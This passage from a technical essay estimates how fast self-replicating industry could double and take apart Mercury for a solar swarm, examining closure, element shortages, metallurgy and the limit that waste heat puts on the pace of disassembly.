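This gives λ = 0.054 and a doubling time of 13 days. If building the factories took no energy, the doubling time would be 7 days. The aluminium pot recovers the energy used to build it fairly quickly, but it contributes 46 of the 154, more than any other process, because so much of the system's energy passes through it. A chip factory takes 151 days to recover its energy but contributes only 17, because the design needs few chips.

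Delays in building pots and processing materials account for the rest of the doubling time, lengthening it from 13 days to 16. A pot takes up to five weeks to build, partly because its lining cracks if it warms up too fast. Energy spent t days before the pot makes any metal could have built other machines, which would have multiplied by e^(λt) in the meantime, so that energy is counted e^(λt) times. When the economy doubles every 16 days, the energy for a pot that takes five weeks to build counts about 2.3 times over. The delays in processing materials are shorter.

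The equation for the Mercury swarm has the same form, with the processing delay in place of the construction delay. That delay is so long that productivity has little effect on growth. A one-sector version in *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that when delays are short compared with the doubling time, machines that are twice as productive make growth almost twice as fast.

The estimate of 9 to 23 days comes from a design that exists only on paper, and Binder worked out its components and factories with the help of an AI model, Claude. Manufacturers do not yet make the design's solar cells at scale, and researchers have run the catalyst in its batteries for only hundreds of hours. It is reassuring that the 1,000-kilometre system with batteries still doubled in 32 days when Binder assumed as much equipment as today's industries use, instead of the purpose-designed factories.

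More importantly, these figures are limits set by energy alone. They show that power supply need not prevent doubling within weeks, but the robots, vehicles and chips would have to multiply just as quickly, and Binder thinks these could limit growth more than energy does. Even with free energy, today's factories would still need five and a half months to double.

### Microbes, flies and miniature factories

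The fastest-growing microalgae and cyanobacteria double every couple of hours in good conditions. Forethought suggests two guides to how fast machines might eventually multiply: fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, and rats, whose populations take about six weeks. Unlike microbes, these animals have brains and can respond to their surroundings in complicated ways.

Small size accounts for much of this speed. A small body has more surface relative to its volume, so it can take in material faster for its mass, and its parts have shorter distances to move. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* applied the same reasoning to machine shops. Most industrial processes run N times faster when everything is N times smaller, although ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The engineer started with a doubling time of about a year and estimated that round-the-clock work,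 short-lived equipment and machines at one-fifth scale would together reduce it to about five weeks.

Microbial doubling times are hard to apply to Mercury. Algae grow in water that brings them dissolved nutrients, and they build soft cells out of light elements. A swarm project has to smelt metal, generate electricity for other machines, send power over long distances and run launchers large enough to throw rock off a planet, none of which algae do. Giving a microbe-sized machine those abilities would mean adding parts, and larger and more complex organisms generally take longer to reproduce.

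A reader of Forethought's essay *The Industrial Explosion* proposed a way round this. Tiny fly-like organisms would multiply quickly, then merge through metamorphosis into large robots, which would build ordinary factories. Natural metamorphosis rearranges the body of a single animal, though, and merging millions of them would be a different process. The miniature machine shop is more plausible, because small machine tools can make parts for larger ones. The five-week figure for it is still one engineer's estimate, and nobody has built such a shop.

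### Two replicators from 1980

The best-known replicator designed for use in space is a lunar factory from a 1980 NASA summer study, described in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). A 100-tonne seed would land on the Moon, spend a year unpacking itself under a canopy of solar cells, and then make 100 tonnes of its own components every working year.

The study's often-cited one-year replication time was a trial value that the team adopted before estimating what machines a factory would need to achieve it. The machines would have a total mass of 63 to 146 tonnes and need 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts of power. A factory that makes 100 tonnes a year would take about eight months to reproduce its own mass at the low end of the mass range and about 17 months at the high end. One year is therefore consistent with the team's rough component estimates, which the team presented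 as a proof of principle.

The study's growth table also allows two calendar years for each working year, which would fit a solar-powered factory that sits idle during the lunar night, half of the time. On this reading, a one-year replicator doubles every two calendar years. In the table's faster case, all the finished factories help to build the next one. The stock then multiplies by 2.7 every working year instead of 2, and doubles in 0.69 working years. Binder's caps have the same relation between payback time and doubling time.

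The slowest design is in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980). A starship would drop a 443-tonne seed on a moon of a Jupiter-like planet, where it would grow into a 346,000-tonne factory over 500 years. The factory would then spend another 500 years building a new starship. The growth phase averages one doubling every 52 years, so 55 doublings would take nearly 2,900 years.

That pace has little bearing on Mercury, because Freitas chose the 500 years as part of the mission design. The growth time cancels out of the two equations that set the factory's size, so they give the same mass for a growth phase of 50 years. The machines in the design could work much faster than its schedule requires. Freitas used data from a study of a 4,750-tonne refinery for lunar soil, which would produce its own weight in aluminium in 32 days, and assumed that future refineries would do ten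 times better.

| System | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US methods of 2017, fully automated | 9 months to 1.2 years | Data from working industry |
| The same, on solar or nuclear power | 17 to 18 months before delays | Data from working industry, projected energy costs |
| Best current and historical methods | 4 to 8 months | Data from working industry, in new combinations |
| Forethought's robots | About a year | Rough ratios from working industry |
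| Machine shop at one-fifth scale | 5 weeks | Paper estimate |
| Minimal solar power system | 9 to 23 days | Paper design, limited by energy only |
| NASA's lunar factory | 1 working year | Assumed, then checked against a paper design |
| Freitas's probe factory | 52 years | Follows from an assumed 500 years |
| Microalgae | A few hours | Observed, but not in anything like a factory |

### Moving the estimate to Mercury

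Mercury's great advantage is sunlight. A flat panel on the equator would receive about 2.9 kilowatts per square metre, averaged over day and night, which is about 14 times as much as at a sunny site on Earth. Mercury has no rain, wind or damp, so panels could omit the moisture barriers that account for more than a quarter of the energy used to make Binder's film.

The film itself would not survive, because two-thirds of its mass is plastic that melts below 170 °C and the ground near the equator reaches about 430 °C around noon. Metal mirrors that heat a boiler, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, would work better there. They would be heavier, but the stronger sunlight makes the extra mass acceptable.

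Nights are a bigger problem, because each lasts about 88 Earth days. Binder's batteries take 3.8 joules to build for every joule they store, which is a small amount of energy when they only have to last twelve hours. Building enough batteries to run a factory through a night on Mercury would take as much energy as the factory uses in 11 months. The batteries would also need a supply of oxygen, which the design draws from the air. Shutting down every night would avoid the need for batteries, but it would roughly double the doubling time, and smelters would take another week or two to warm up each morning.

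Power lines look better. The distance from the edge of the sunlit side to the middle of the night side is about 3,800 kilometres at the equator. Binder's design has a payback time of about six weeks when it sends daytime power 3,000 kilometres, which is long for a power system but short compared with the year that the rest of industry needs. The distances are shorter near the poles, where some high ground gets sunlight almost all the time. Night is mainly a handicap for the seed factory and its first few generations, because it stops mattering once collectors in space can beam power down.

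With power available through the night, the doubling time on Mercury would depend mainly on how fast the machinery works, because energy would be plentiful. Running NASA's lunar factory for a year at its nominal 1.7 megawatts takes about 540 million joules for each kilogram of new factory. One square metre of collector in space, delivering 3 kilowatts, would supply that in two days.

Mercury also has no existing industry. Binder's economy begins with working examples of all 400 industries, though it needs several years to bring them into the right proportions. A seed on Mercury would have to carry or make every kind of machine it depends on. Shrinking the seed is also difficult, because some processes can't be scaled down below a certain size. The NASA team estimated that the smallest practical version of its main chemical plant would be about a tonne, and many parts of the 100-tonne seed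 were already near their minimum size.

A favourable estimate starts from Binder's five and a half months for an industry with free energy. That figure leaves out construction delays. Putting an average delay of three and a half months into the delay equation, midway between Binder's values for buildings and equipment, raises it to between seven and eight months. (The same delay reproduces Binder's own result for the economy with paid-for energy almost exactly.)

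If producing power took as many resources as it does with today's solar panels on Earth, which is an unfavourable assumption, the industry would double in about 20 months with the same delay. If heat, vacuum and the lack of cooling water also doubled the equipment needed to make each machine, the doubling time would rise to a little over three years.

A reasonable estimate of the doubling time for a complete industry using roughly today's methods is therefore eight months to three years, and one to two years seems most likely. Across the full range, 55 doublings would take 37 to 165 years. The eight-month figure matches the doubling time in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan only by coincidence.

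An industry run by advanced AI would also improve its methods as it grew. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. This can't continue indefinitely, because at the fastest of those rates of improvement the doubling time would eventually fall below a second. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings until it reaches a limit. With a limit of six months, which is within Binder's range for existing and historical methods, the 55 doublings take 29 years. With a limit of one month, they take nine years, but the only evidence that an industry could grow that fast comes from paper designs and animals.

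## Checking whether every part and element can be made on Mercury

A doubling time of one to two years holds only if Mercury's industry can copy all of itself. Its closure is the share of its own mass that it can make on site. Even at 96 per cent closure, an industry growing towards the scale of a planet would soon need more parts than the Earth could send. Full closure depends on which elements Mercury's rock contains, and on whether machines can turn them into everything from furnace bricks to computer chips.

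### Mass, parts and information

Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the lunar factory from NASA's summer study, divide closure into matter, energy and information. Mercury has plenty of energy. Matter is harder, because a factory can have every element it needs but still be unable to make a particular part. A one-tonne robot might contain a few grams of computer chips. A factory that made everything except those chips would have a closure above 99.999 per cent by mass but could not finish a single robot.

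Filling such a gap means adding a machine, which has parts of its own, and some of those need further machines. Freitas and Zachary note that the list of parts stays finite if each part adds fewer than one new part on average. If the average is r, a list of N parts grows to N/(1 − r), so it doubles at r = 0.5 and becomes ten times as long at r = 0.9. A finite list must exist, since the Earth's economy makes all its own machines. But that economy is enormous, and Freitas and Zachary write that the minimum size of a self-sufficient one "remains unknown".

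Information is easier to supply. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the NASA study's chapter on the design, puts the full description of the 100-tonne seed at about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Engineers could send it by radio, and each new factory could easily copy it. The factories would still need computers to run the instructions, so the remaining problem is mostly making chips.

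The work can be divided among specialised machines. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a 1995 design by Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt for a colony of such machines, called auxons, which would use sunlight, raw dirt and air to build more auxons and solar panels. Bass, in *Robot, Build Thyself*, pictures them as suitcase-sized robots running on ceramic tracks through the New Mexico desert, where some scrape up an inch of soil and others process it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists the auxons at about 20 kilograms, with a replication time of four and a half months. The 20 kilograms can mislead, because only the whole colony has anything like full closure. Mercury also has no air, which is one of the colony's three inputs.

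### What NASA's study left to the Earth

The often-cited closure figures of 90 to 96 per cent in NASA's *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* come from earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to copy themselves. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The NASA team also made its own calculation, which covered elements only. For each element, it worked out how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to make one kilogram of new factory:

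extraction ratio = (element's share of the factory) / (its share of the soil × the fraction recovered).

The element with the highest ratio determines how much soil the factory has to dig. The team tried three lists of elements. The first, which copied the full mix of 84 elements used by American industry, required 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. A list of 28 elements required 1,631 kilograms, and a list of 18, chosen for the lunar factory, required only 45. For all three lists, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for a closure above 90 per cent. The last few per cent required tens to hundreds of times as much digging as the rest, and the team suggested that importing them might be cheaper.

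The 18-element list comes from the study's appendix on chemistry, *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*. It covers structural metals, furnace linings, insulation, solar cells, chips and the chemicals needed to refine them. Extracting all 84 elements would raise the factory's copying time to between 100 and 1,000 years. Of the 18, only hydrogen was critical. The factory would recover about 200 kilograms of it a year from 4,000 tonnes of soil, just enough for its needs if it lost no more than 5 per cent.

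This is a respectable argument that the elements are available on the Moon. It gives much less evidence that the parts can be made, because the team did not break the factory down piece by piece, which they considered beyond the scope of the study. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets a stricter standard, which requires the factory to make all its own components and every tool used to make them.

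### How a small import share ends exponential growth

Importing the last few per cent makes sense for one factory on the Moon, but it fails for an industry that keeps doubling, because the imports have to double too.

At closure c, each kilogram of new industry contains (1 − c) kilograms of imports. If deliveries cannot exceed S kilograms a year, the industry can add at most S/(1 − c) kilograms a year, however large it is. Its mass grows exponentially at rate λ until it reaches S/(λ(1 − c)), and linearly after that.

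A billion kilograms, delivered every year, is about 60 times the total mass that rockets carried into space between 1990 and 2010, based on the launch figures in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*. If deliveries were limited to that amount, an industry that started at 100 tonnes, doubled every year and imported 4 per cent of its mass would reach the limit after 18 or 19 years, when it weighed 36 million tonnes. After that it could add only 25 million tonnes a year. The table shows how long it would take at the limit to build 10²⁰ kilograms, about a third of the mass of a complete thin-film swarm.

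| Imported share | Example | Most that industry can add in a year | Time to build 10²⁰ kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Vitamin parts, high estimate | 10¹⁰ kg | 10 billion years |
| 4 per cent | Vitamin parts, low estimate | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ kg | 4 billion years |
| 1 part in a million | One gram of chips per tonne | 10¹⁵ kg | 100,000 years |
| 3 parts in 10 billion | 0.3 milligrams per tonne | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ kg | 30 years |

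Even the last row is generous, because it assumes that imports accumulate from the first day for use in the final years, when an industry that keeps doubling does most of its building.

The allowable imported share would be larger if only the machines, and not the collectors, needed imported parts. Mirrors are simple, and a factory can make them quickly. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* mentions a 1979 design that would produce its own mass in metal goods in under six days. Machines that fast could make a complete thin-film swarm in a year if they weighed about 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms in total. Thirty years of deliveries would then allow an imported share of about 6 parts in a billion, which is nearly 20 times larger but still only 6 milligrams per tonne.

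Sending more from the Earth would not help much either. Four per cent of 10²⁰ kilograms is the mass of a layer of rock three metres deep across the Earth's whole surface, including the sea floor. Lifting it out of the Earth's gravity would take as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the planet in about 46 years. The Moon or the asteroids could supply some of it, but an industry there would have to grow just as fast and supply all its own parts and materials.

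Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, reach the same conclusion for the Moon. They accept that nearly full closure is far easier than full closure, because chip-making equipment is heavy and would take up much of a young industry's effort. But they find that within a few decades even the tiny chips would cost too much to launch. They therefore propose starting with a set of machines that cannot copy itself. These machines would build cruder ones, roughly at the level of 1700s technology, and each later generation would be more capable. The industry would import whole machines at first, then boxes of electronics, then only chips. The fourth generation would build the lithography machines that print circuits, and the fifth would make its own chips. They estimate that this could take about 20 years and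 require landing as little as 12 tonnes from Earth.

*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* starts from a more capable factory, which also imports its most complicated machinery from Earth. After 10 to 12 doublings, the colony would weigh several million tonnes and make almost all its machinery locally. That is early enough to keep imports manageable, since a colony of 3 million tonnes that doubled every year and imported 4 per cent of its new mass would need about 80,000 tonnes of deliveries a year, well below the limit in the example. Staffing is a worse problem, because astronauts would run the factory on Mercury and their number would have to almost double whenever the factory did. The plan can therefore only reach the scale of a planet if machines take over their work.

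### Mercury's chemistry

Most of the data on Mercury's surface come from NASA's MESSENGER spacecraft, which orbited the planet from 2011 to 2015. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese mission, was due to enter orbit in November 2026 and begin its main observations in 2027. The table compares the Mercury surface figures collected in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* with the NASA team's averages for the Moon's dark plains.

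| Element | Mercury's surface | Lunar plains |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | 8 to 17% | 5.8% |
| Aluminium | 5 to 10% | 6.8% |
| Sodium | 3 to 5% | 0.3% |
| Carbon | 1 to 3%, as graphite | 0.01% |
| Iron | 0.6 to 1.7% | 13.2% |
| Chromium | 0.13 to 0.15% | 0.26% |
| Manganese | 0.10 to 0.12% | 0.17% |

Iron would be scarce for most of the project, even though Mercury is about 70 per cent metal. Nearly all of that metal is in the core, which begins roughly 400 kilometres down. Miners working inward from the surface would have to remove about 30 per cent of the planet's mass to reach it. Under the delay equation for Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, they would get there only about 15 months before the end of a 36-year project, so the industry would do nearly all its doubling on rock that contains very little iron.

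For a factory that is half iron by mass, NASA's formula gives an extraction ratio of about 4 on the Moon and between 32 and 90 on Mercury. Collectors made from an iron film 0.001 millimetres thick around the Sun would use all the iron in the outer 90 to 270 kilometres of Mercury, if the deeper rock were as poor in iron as the surface. The earlier figure of 1.5 kilometres assumed that all of the rock was usable.

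Aluminium solves most of this problem. A film of the same thickness weighs a third as much, and miners could get enough for a complete swarm from the outer 5 to 10 kilometres of the planet. Smelting takes around 80 million joules per kilogram, but a square metre of film contains so little metal that a collector delivering 3 kilowatts would supply the energy used to smelt it in just over a minute. Builders could also use aluminium and magnesium for frames, cables and much of the machinery. They would still need iron for hard tools, magnets and hot engines, so the early industry would have to process a lot of rock for a fairly small amount of steel.

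Mercury's carbon is unexpectedly useful for making metals. Furnaces on Earth use carbon to strip oxygen from metal ore, and *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* gives reactions in which Mercury's graphite could extract iron, chromium and manganese from sulphide minerals. A kilogram of Mercury's rock contains 10 to 30 grams of carbon, and extracting its iron would take less than 4 grams. Extracting its aluminium in smelters with graphite electrodes would consume at least 17 to 33 grams, so the smelters would have to recover carbon from their exhaust gases.

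Hydrogen is much scarcer. Permanently shaded craters near the poles hold at least 9 billion tonnes of ice, which contains about a billion tonnes of hydrogen. NASA's lunar factory needed 2 kilograms of hydrogen per tonne of factory, mainly because it refined metals with acids and water. At that rate, the ice would supply 500 billion tonnes of industry, which a 100-tonne seed would reach after 32 doublings. An industry of 10²⁰ kilograms would need 200,000 times as much hydrogen. Unless the ice deposits are vastly larger than this minimum, Mercury's main refineries will have to work without water, for example by melting rock and passing a current through it. The NASA team found that dry, high-temperature methods use far more energy than wet ones, and although energy is plentiful on Mercury, all of it ends up as heat.

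### Testing a solar film against the planet

A solar collector can be light and take little energy to make, but still be impossible to build from Mercury's rock. Binder's plastic solar film is a good test because Binder calculated how much of each scarce element a large solar power system would require. Earth's known reserves of caesium and iodine would run short at around 100 terawatts, and its tin reserves at around 1,000.

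Binder's totals, which include cables and voltage converters, correspond to the amounts per square metre in the table below. These elements have not been measured well enough on Mercury, so the table uses the Moon's abundances. It also assumes perfect recovery.

| Element | Amount per square metre of film | Rock to process per square metre | Rock for a complete swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.08 g | 210 kg | 27 times Mercury's mass |
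| Tin | 0.33 g | 370 kg | 46 times Mercury's mass |
| Copper | 23 g | 1,600 kg | 210 times Mercury's mass |
| Iodine | 2.4 g | 1,200 tonnes | 150,000 times Mercury's mass |

Mercury could be richer than the Moon in some of these elements. It has 10 to 17 times as much sodium, and because iodine also boils off easily, Mercury may have more of that too. But even if Mercury's rock held a thousand times as much iodine as the Moon's, the swarm would still need the iodine from another 150 Mercurys.

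Mercury's known polar ice also holds far too little hydrogen to make the plastic for a complete swarm. Each square metre of film contains about 68 grams of plastic, including nearly 10 grams of hydrogen. All the hydrogen in that ice would make enough film to cover Mercury's surface about 1.4 times, or a few billionths of a complete swarm.

The film's payback time of days therefore cannot be assumed for a swarm built from Mercury, but a different design avoids most of the shortages. Aluminium can replace the copper, and silicon solar cells need only silicon, aluminium, oxygen and traces of phosphorus and boron, according to *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*. Mirrors could reduce the area of cells, but the cells would still need very pure silicon and precisely deposited layers, which an early factory might not be able to produce.

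Heat engines are easier to make but much heavier. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* puts the efficiency of potassium-vapour turbines at 14 to 17 per cent and their mass at 4 to 5 kilograms per kilowatt, plus another 6 to 24 for the radiators that cool them. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, such an engine would produce about 1.4 kilowatts for each square metre of mirror and weigh between 14 and 40 kilograms with its radiators. Half of Mercury supplies only 3.92 kilograms for each square metre of a complete swarm. Giving every mirror such an engine would take between two and five times the mass of Mercury.

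Heavy engines would slow the work but not prevent it, because taking the planet apart requires much less than a complete swarm. With these masses and efficiencies, the delay equation gives a doubling time of 13 to 17 months instead of 8, and removing Mercury takes 54 to 70 years instead of 36. The longer estimates leave out losses in beaming the power, which the original plan included.

### A metallurgist's objections

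Self-copying machines need more than raw elements. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026), published on the space-exploration blog Centauri Dreams, argues that the hardest part of self-copying is mining local material and building a copy from it, a step people cover in a single phrase. Marinko, who has worked in metallurgy and industrial process engineering, was writing about interstellar probes that get their material from asteroids, so some of the objections are weaker on Mercury and others are stronger.

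The first is about concentrating ore. Factories on Earth separate useful minerals from waste by letting them sink, floating them in water or burning material in air. Asteroids have almost no gravity, no liquid water and no air, and magnetic and electrostatic methods work poorly on fine, clinging dust. Commenters proposed spinning the factory for artificial gravity and using magnets to collect metallic iron. Mercury has 38 per cent of Earth's gravity, so heavy grains will sink there without spinning the factory. But it has no air and little water, and most of its surface iron is in sulphides that a simple magnet will not pick up.

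Marinko's second objection is that smelting depends on supplies that people on Earth take for granted. Furnaces need carbon or hydrogen to extract the metal, and heat-resistant linings that are themselves made in furnaces. Commenters replied that some asteroids contain 3 to 5 per cent organic material, which could supply the carbon. Marinko (2026), in *What the Comments Taught Me*, accepted the correction but pointed out that somebody still has to concentrate the material. The objection about carbon is weaker on Mercury, which has graphite.

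Commenters also suggested avoiding linings by levitating the metal in a magnetic field and melting it with an induction coil. Marinko agreed this would work for metal that is already pure, but noted that a bare ball of liquid metal radiates heat that a lined furnace would keep in. Levitation does not help with extracting metal from ore, which takes a hot, closed vessel full of aggressive chemicals. Making iron powder without melting it also requires long, lined furnaces. The commenter Abelard Lindsey recalled a chemist's estimate that lining technology for space would take a decade or two to develop, and Marinko called that fair.

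The seed could bring its first furnace linings from Earth and use them to make the next set on Mercury. Mercury's rock contains plenty of magnesium, and NASA's list of lining materials includes magnesium oxide, silica and alumina. Making linings this way is a serious development project, but the problem is largely solved once the first furnace works.

The third objection is about the last few per cent of closure. Marinko's example is wire insulation. Almost all wire insulation on Earth is plastic, and glass or ceramic substitutes are brittle, heavy and hard to apply to thin wire. Commenters suggested glass coatings, wires set in baked ceramic powder, or plastic made from asteroid carbon and water. Mercury's heat and shortage of hydrogen make plastic a poor choice. Ceramic insulation would work, but it would make motors and transformers bulkier.

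Nobody had a good answer for how to make computer chips on Mercury. Marinko notes that a modern chip factory uses tens of thousands of specialised inputs and may be the most complex thing people have built. Lindsey, who has worked in the electronics industry, agreed that making chips was the biggest obstacle, though the vacuum of space would replace some of the equipment. The elements are not the difficulty, since the NASA team calculated that 4 kilograms of boron, one of the rarest ingredients on its list, would be enough for at least a tonne of chips.

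Marinko also asked whether anyone had drawn up a full process plan, with real flows of material, for turning raw rock into finished machine parts. The NASA appendix partly does this, with a plan for refining lunar soil that uses 34 pieces of equipment and 111 pipe junctions. But the plan stops at producing pure materials, and it relies on hydrogen-rich acids that Mercury could not supply in bulk. Even less had been tested in the field when Metzger and colleagues wrote, as NASA had tried only basic systems for extracting oxygen from soil. Marinko has started a project called Hephaistos to list every component that a probe could not make for itself, along with the mass of each, which is required for the import calculation.

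### Delays, slowdowns and hard stops

How much a gap in closure affects the schedule depends on how long the gap lasts. Learning to make furnace linings or building the first chip factory delays the start of rapid growth, but only once. Metzger's 20 years and the decade or two for linings give a rough idea of how long that delay would be. The two could overlap, and engineers could do much of the work on Earth before launching anything. Advanced AI would probably help most here, because the work is largely design and testing.

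Poorer substitutes lengthen every doubling, so they delay a long project more. If ceramic insulation, coarse chips and iron-poor rock together made each doubling 20 per cent longer, 55 doublings of 18 months would take 99 years instead of 82. The estimate of eight months to three years for Mercury's doubling time already allows for twice the usual equipment, which covers some of this delay but not the effect of a collector that weighs ten times as much as planned.

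Growth would stop completely only if industry needed something it could not make, replace or import in sufficient quantity. Marinko gives the example of a factory that makes 99 per cent of itself and stops growing when its stock of the remaining 1 per cent runs out. Even a large stock would not delay this for long, since enough parts for a million copies would last for only 20 doublings.

Scarce elements seem unlikely to block the work if designers choose materials to suit Mercury, though hydrogen could if the refineries depended on it. Chips are the most serious potential obstacle, because nobody knows how small a complete chip industry can be. If each tonne of industry needed a gram of imported chips, deliveries were limited to a billion kilograms a year and the industry doubled annually, exponential growth would end after about 34 doublings. The industry would then weigh 1.4 × 10¹⁵ kilograms,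 less than a hundred-millionth of Mercury's mass.

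## How much heat Mercury's surface can shed

If the industry solves the chip problem and keeps doubling, collectors in space could supply almost any amount of power. But much of the power used on Mercury would turn into heat, which the surface can only radiate into space because the planet has no air or water to carry it away. This limits how fast material can leave, however many collectors and machines there are. With the energy losses assumed in the 31-year plan and a surface at 1,000 K, the work would take about 200,000 years.

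### What a hot surface can radiate

Under the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface of area A at temperature T radiates at most

P = σAT⁴,

where σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Kelvins count degrees from absolute zero, so 1,000 K is 727 °C. Because of the fourth power, a surface that is twice as hot radiates 16 times as much heat. The table applies the law to the whole surface of Mercury.

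| Surface temperature | Heat radiated | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| 700 K | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ W | Plastics, ordinary silicon chips, the strongest permanent magnets |
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ W | Aluminium and magnesium melt; ordinary steel loses most of its strength |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ W | Iron and most rock melt |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10²⁰ W | Iron and rock are close to boiling, and evaporate fast in a vacuum |
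| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10²¹ W | Even the most heat-resistant solids are close to melting |

The temperature in the first row is about as high as Mercury's surface reaches today, according to JAXA's *Mercury quantities*. At 1,000 K, the surface would radiate about 25 times as much heat as it absorbs from the Sun, so sunlight would use up little of the planet's cooling capacity.

The last row comes from the essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, which names tantalum hafnium carbide, with a melting point of around 4,000 K, as the most heat-resistant material available. The temperatures in the table are those of the radiating surface, and machines behind it could be cooler if refrigerators pumped their heat outwards. But, as the essay notes, a refrigerator's hot side would have to survive the temperature of the surface. Pumping heat also takes power, which adds to the heat.

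In the 31-year schedule, the power sent to Mercury reaches about 10²⁴ watts near the end. That is about 240,000 times what the surface can radiate at 1,000 K, and 2,900 times what it can radiate at 3,000 K. If all that power became heat, the surface would have to reach about 22,000 K to radiate it away. At the full output of the Sun, it would have to reach 97,000 K, by the essay's calculation. No solid or liquid surface could exist at either temperature. To keep the surface at 1,000 K while using 10²⁴ watts, the machinery would have to turn less than one part in 200,000 of its power into heat.

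Critics noticed this problem long before the 31-year plan. In *Planetary Dismantlement* (Bradbury 1999), which quotes both sides of the argument over the 11-day estimate, Leitl calls the heat limit "a very stringent constraint indeed". Bradbury admits glossing over it, but expects one of several remedies to work.

Another critic raised the same objection to Armstrong and Sandberg's plan in an online discussion, calculating that even if the process were 90 per cent efficient, Mercury's surface would have to be about 7,000 K, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun. That figure is too low. At 90 per cent efficiency, a tenth of the 10²⁴ watts would become waste heat, and radiating those 10²³ watts would take a surface temperature of about 12,400 K. The critic's 7,000 K would be right for a process that was 99 per cent efficient.

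The critic's other figures are correct. Keeping the surface below the boiling point of silica would require an efficiency of about 99.98 per cent, and keeping the planet from melting would require limiting the heat to around 10¹⁹ watts. The critic thought the project was still possible but would take a few orders of magnitude longer.

### Why the mass leaves at a constant rate

How much longer the work takes depends on the waste ratio, w, the joules of heat released on the planet for each joule spent lifting material off it. If the surface can radiate P watts, at most P/w watts can go into lifting.

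As Mercury shrinks, its weakening gravity makes material easier to lift, but its smaller surface can radiate less heat. These effects on the speed of the work cancel exactly if the planet has the same density throughout.

The cancellation takes three steps. Lifting a kilogram off a planet of mass M and radius R takes GM/R joules, where G is the gravitational constant. For a planet of uniform density ρ, this equals (4/3)πGρR². The heat that the surface can radiate is 4πR²σT⁴. Dividing the heat by w gives the power available for lifting, and dividing that by the energy per kilogram gives the mass that can leave each second:

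dM/dt = 3σT⁴ / (wGρ).

R has dropped out. The rate depends on temperature, waste ratio and density, and stays the same from the first kilogram to the last.

With w = 1, a surface at 1,000 K and Mercury's average density of 5,427 kilograms per cubic metre, mass can be removed at 4.7 × 10¹¹ kilograms a second. Removing all of Mercury at this rate would take 22,000 years. It would take 1,400 years at 2,000 K and about 280 years at 3,000 K.

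A simpler calculation divides the planet's binding energy by the power it can radiate. For w = 1 and 1,000 K, that gives 13,400 years, which is too short because the calculation uses Mercury's full surface area throughout. When half the mass has gone, only 63 per cent of the area is left. The correct time is 5/3 times as long.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* uses the simpler method. It assumes that half of the power goes into lifting and the other half becomes heat (w = 1), and it considers temperatures from 1,000 K to 4,000 K. It concludes that disassembly would take decades to millennia longer than Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years. Including the factor of 5/3 lengthens the time at 4,000 K from 52 years to 87 but does not change this conclusion.

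In the heat-limited phase, heat alone sets the pace, so more collectors would not speed up the work on Mercury. The 31-year plan would enter this phase early. Under the delay equation, with nine-tenths of the power becoming heat on Mercury, the surface reaches 1,000 K after about 23 years, when only about four millionths of the planet's mass has left. The essay also puts the limit at around two decades, based on the published graph. Letting the surface heat up to 3,000 K would delay the limit by less than five years, because power is more than doubling every year at that stage.

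### How much heat each kilogram can cost

The table gives the time to remove all of Mercury in the heat-limited phase. The second column shows how much heat the process can release per kilogram at the start, when lifting each kilogram takes 9 million joules.

| Waste ratio w | Heat per kilogram at first | 1,000 K | 2,000 K | 3,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 81 million J | 200,000 years | 12,500 years | 2,500 years |
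| 1 | 9 million J | 22,000 years | 1,400 years | 280 years |
| 0.1 | 900,000 J | 2,200 years | 140 years | 28 years |
| 0.01 | 90,000 J | 220 years | 14 years | 3 years |

The first row matches Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption that a tenth of the energy goes into launching, if all the rest becomes heat on the planet. The actual ratio for their plan could be lower, because refined metals store some of the energy used to make them, and orbiting factories could do part of the refining, which would keep that heat off Mercury.

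The second row is closer to what a system that only dug and launched might achieve. For their intergalactic probes, Armstrong and Sandberg assume a launcher that is at least 50 per cent efficient. A launcher on Mercury that was exactly 50 per cent efficient would give w = 1 if its losses heated the planet, before counting the energy used for mining. They also cite theoretical efficiencies close to 100 per cent for electromagnetic launchers with superconducting coils. However, all known superconductors that work at ordinary pressures must be kept far colder than Mercury's sunlit ground, and cooling them takes power.

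The lower rows leave very little energy for anything except lifting. At w = 0.1, the heat allowed per kilogram is roughly enough to melt rock. At w = 0.01, it would warm the rock by only about 180 degrees. Any refining would have to happen somewhere else, and the diggers and launchers would have to waste almost no energy.

On the 31-year schedule, a surface at 1,000 K could release only one joule of heat for every 700 joules used to lift material. At 3,000 K, it could release about one for every nine, but the launchers would have to work on boiling ground. Intermediate temperatures don't solve the problem. At 2,000 K, the ratio is one to 45, and the ground under the machines would still be molten.

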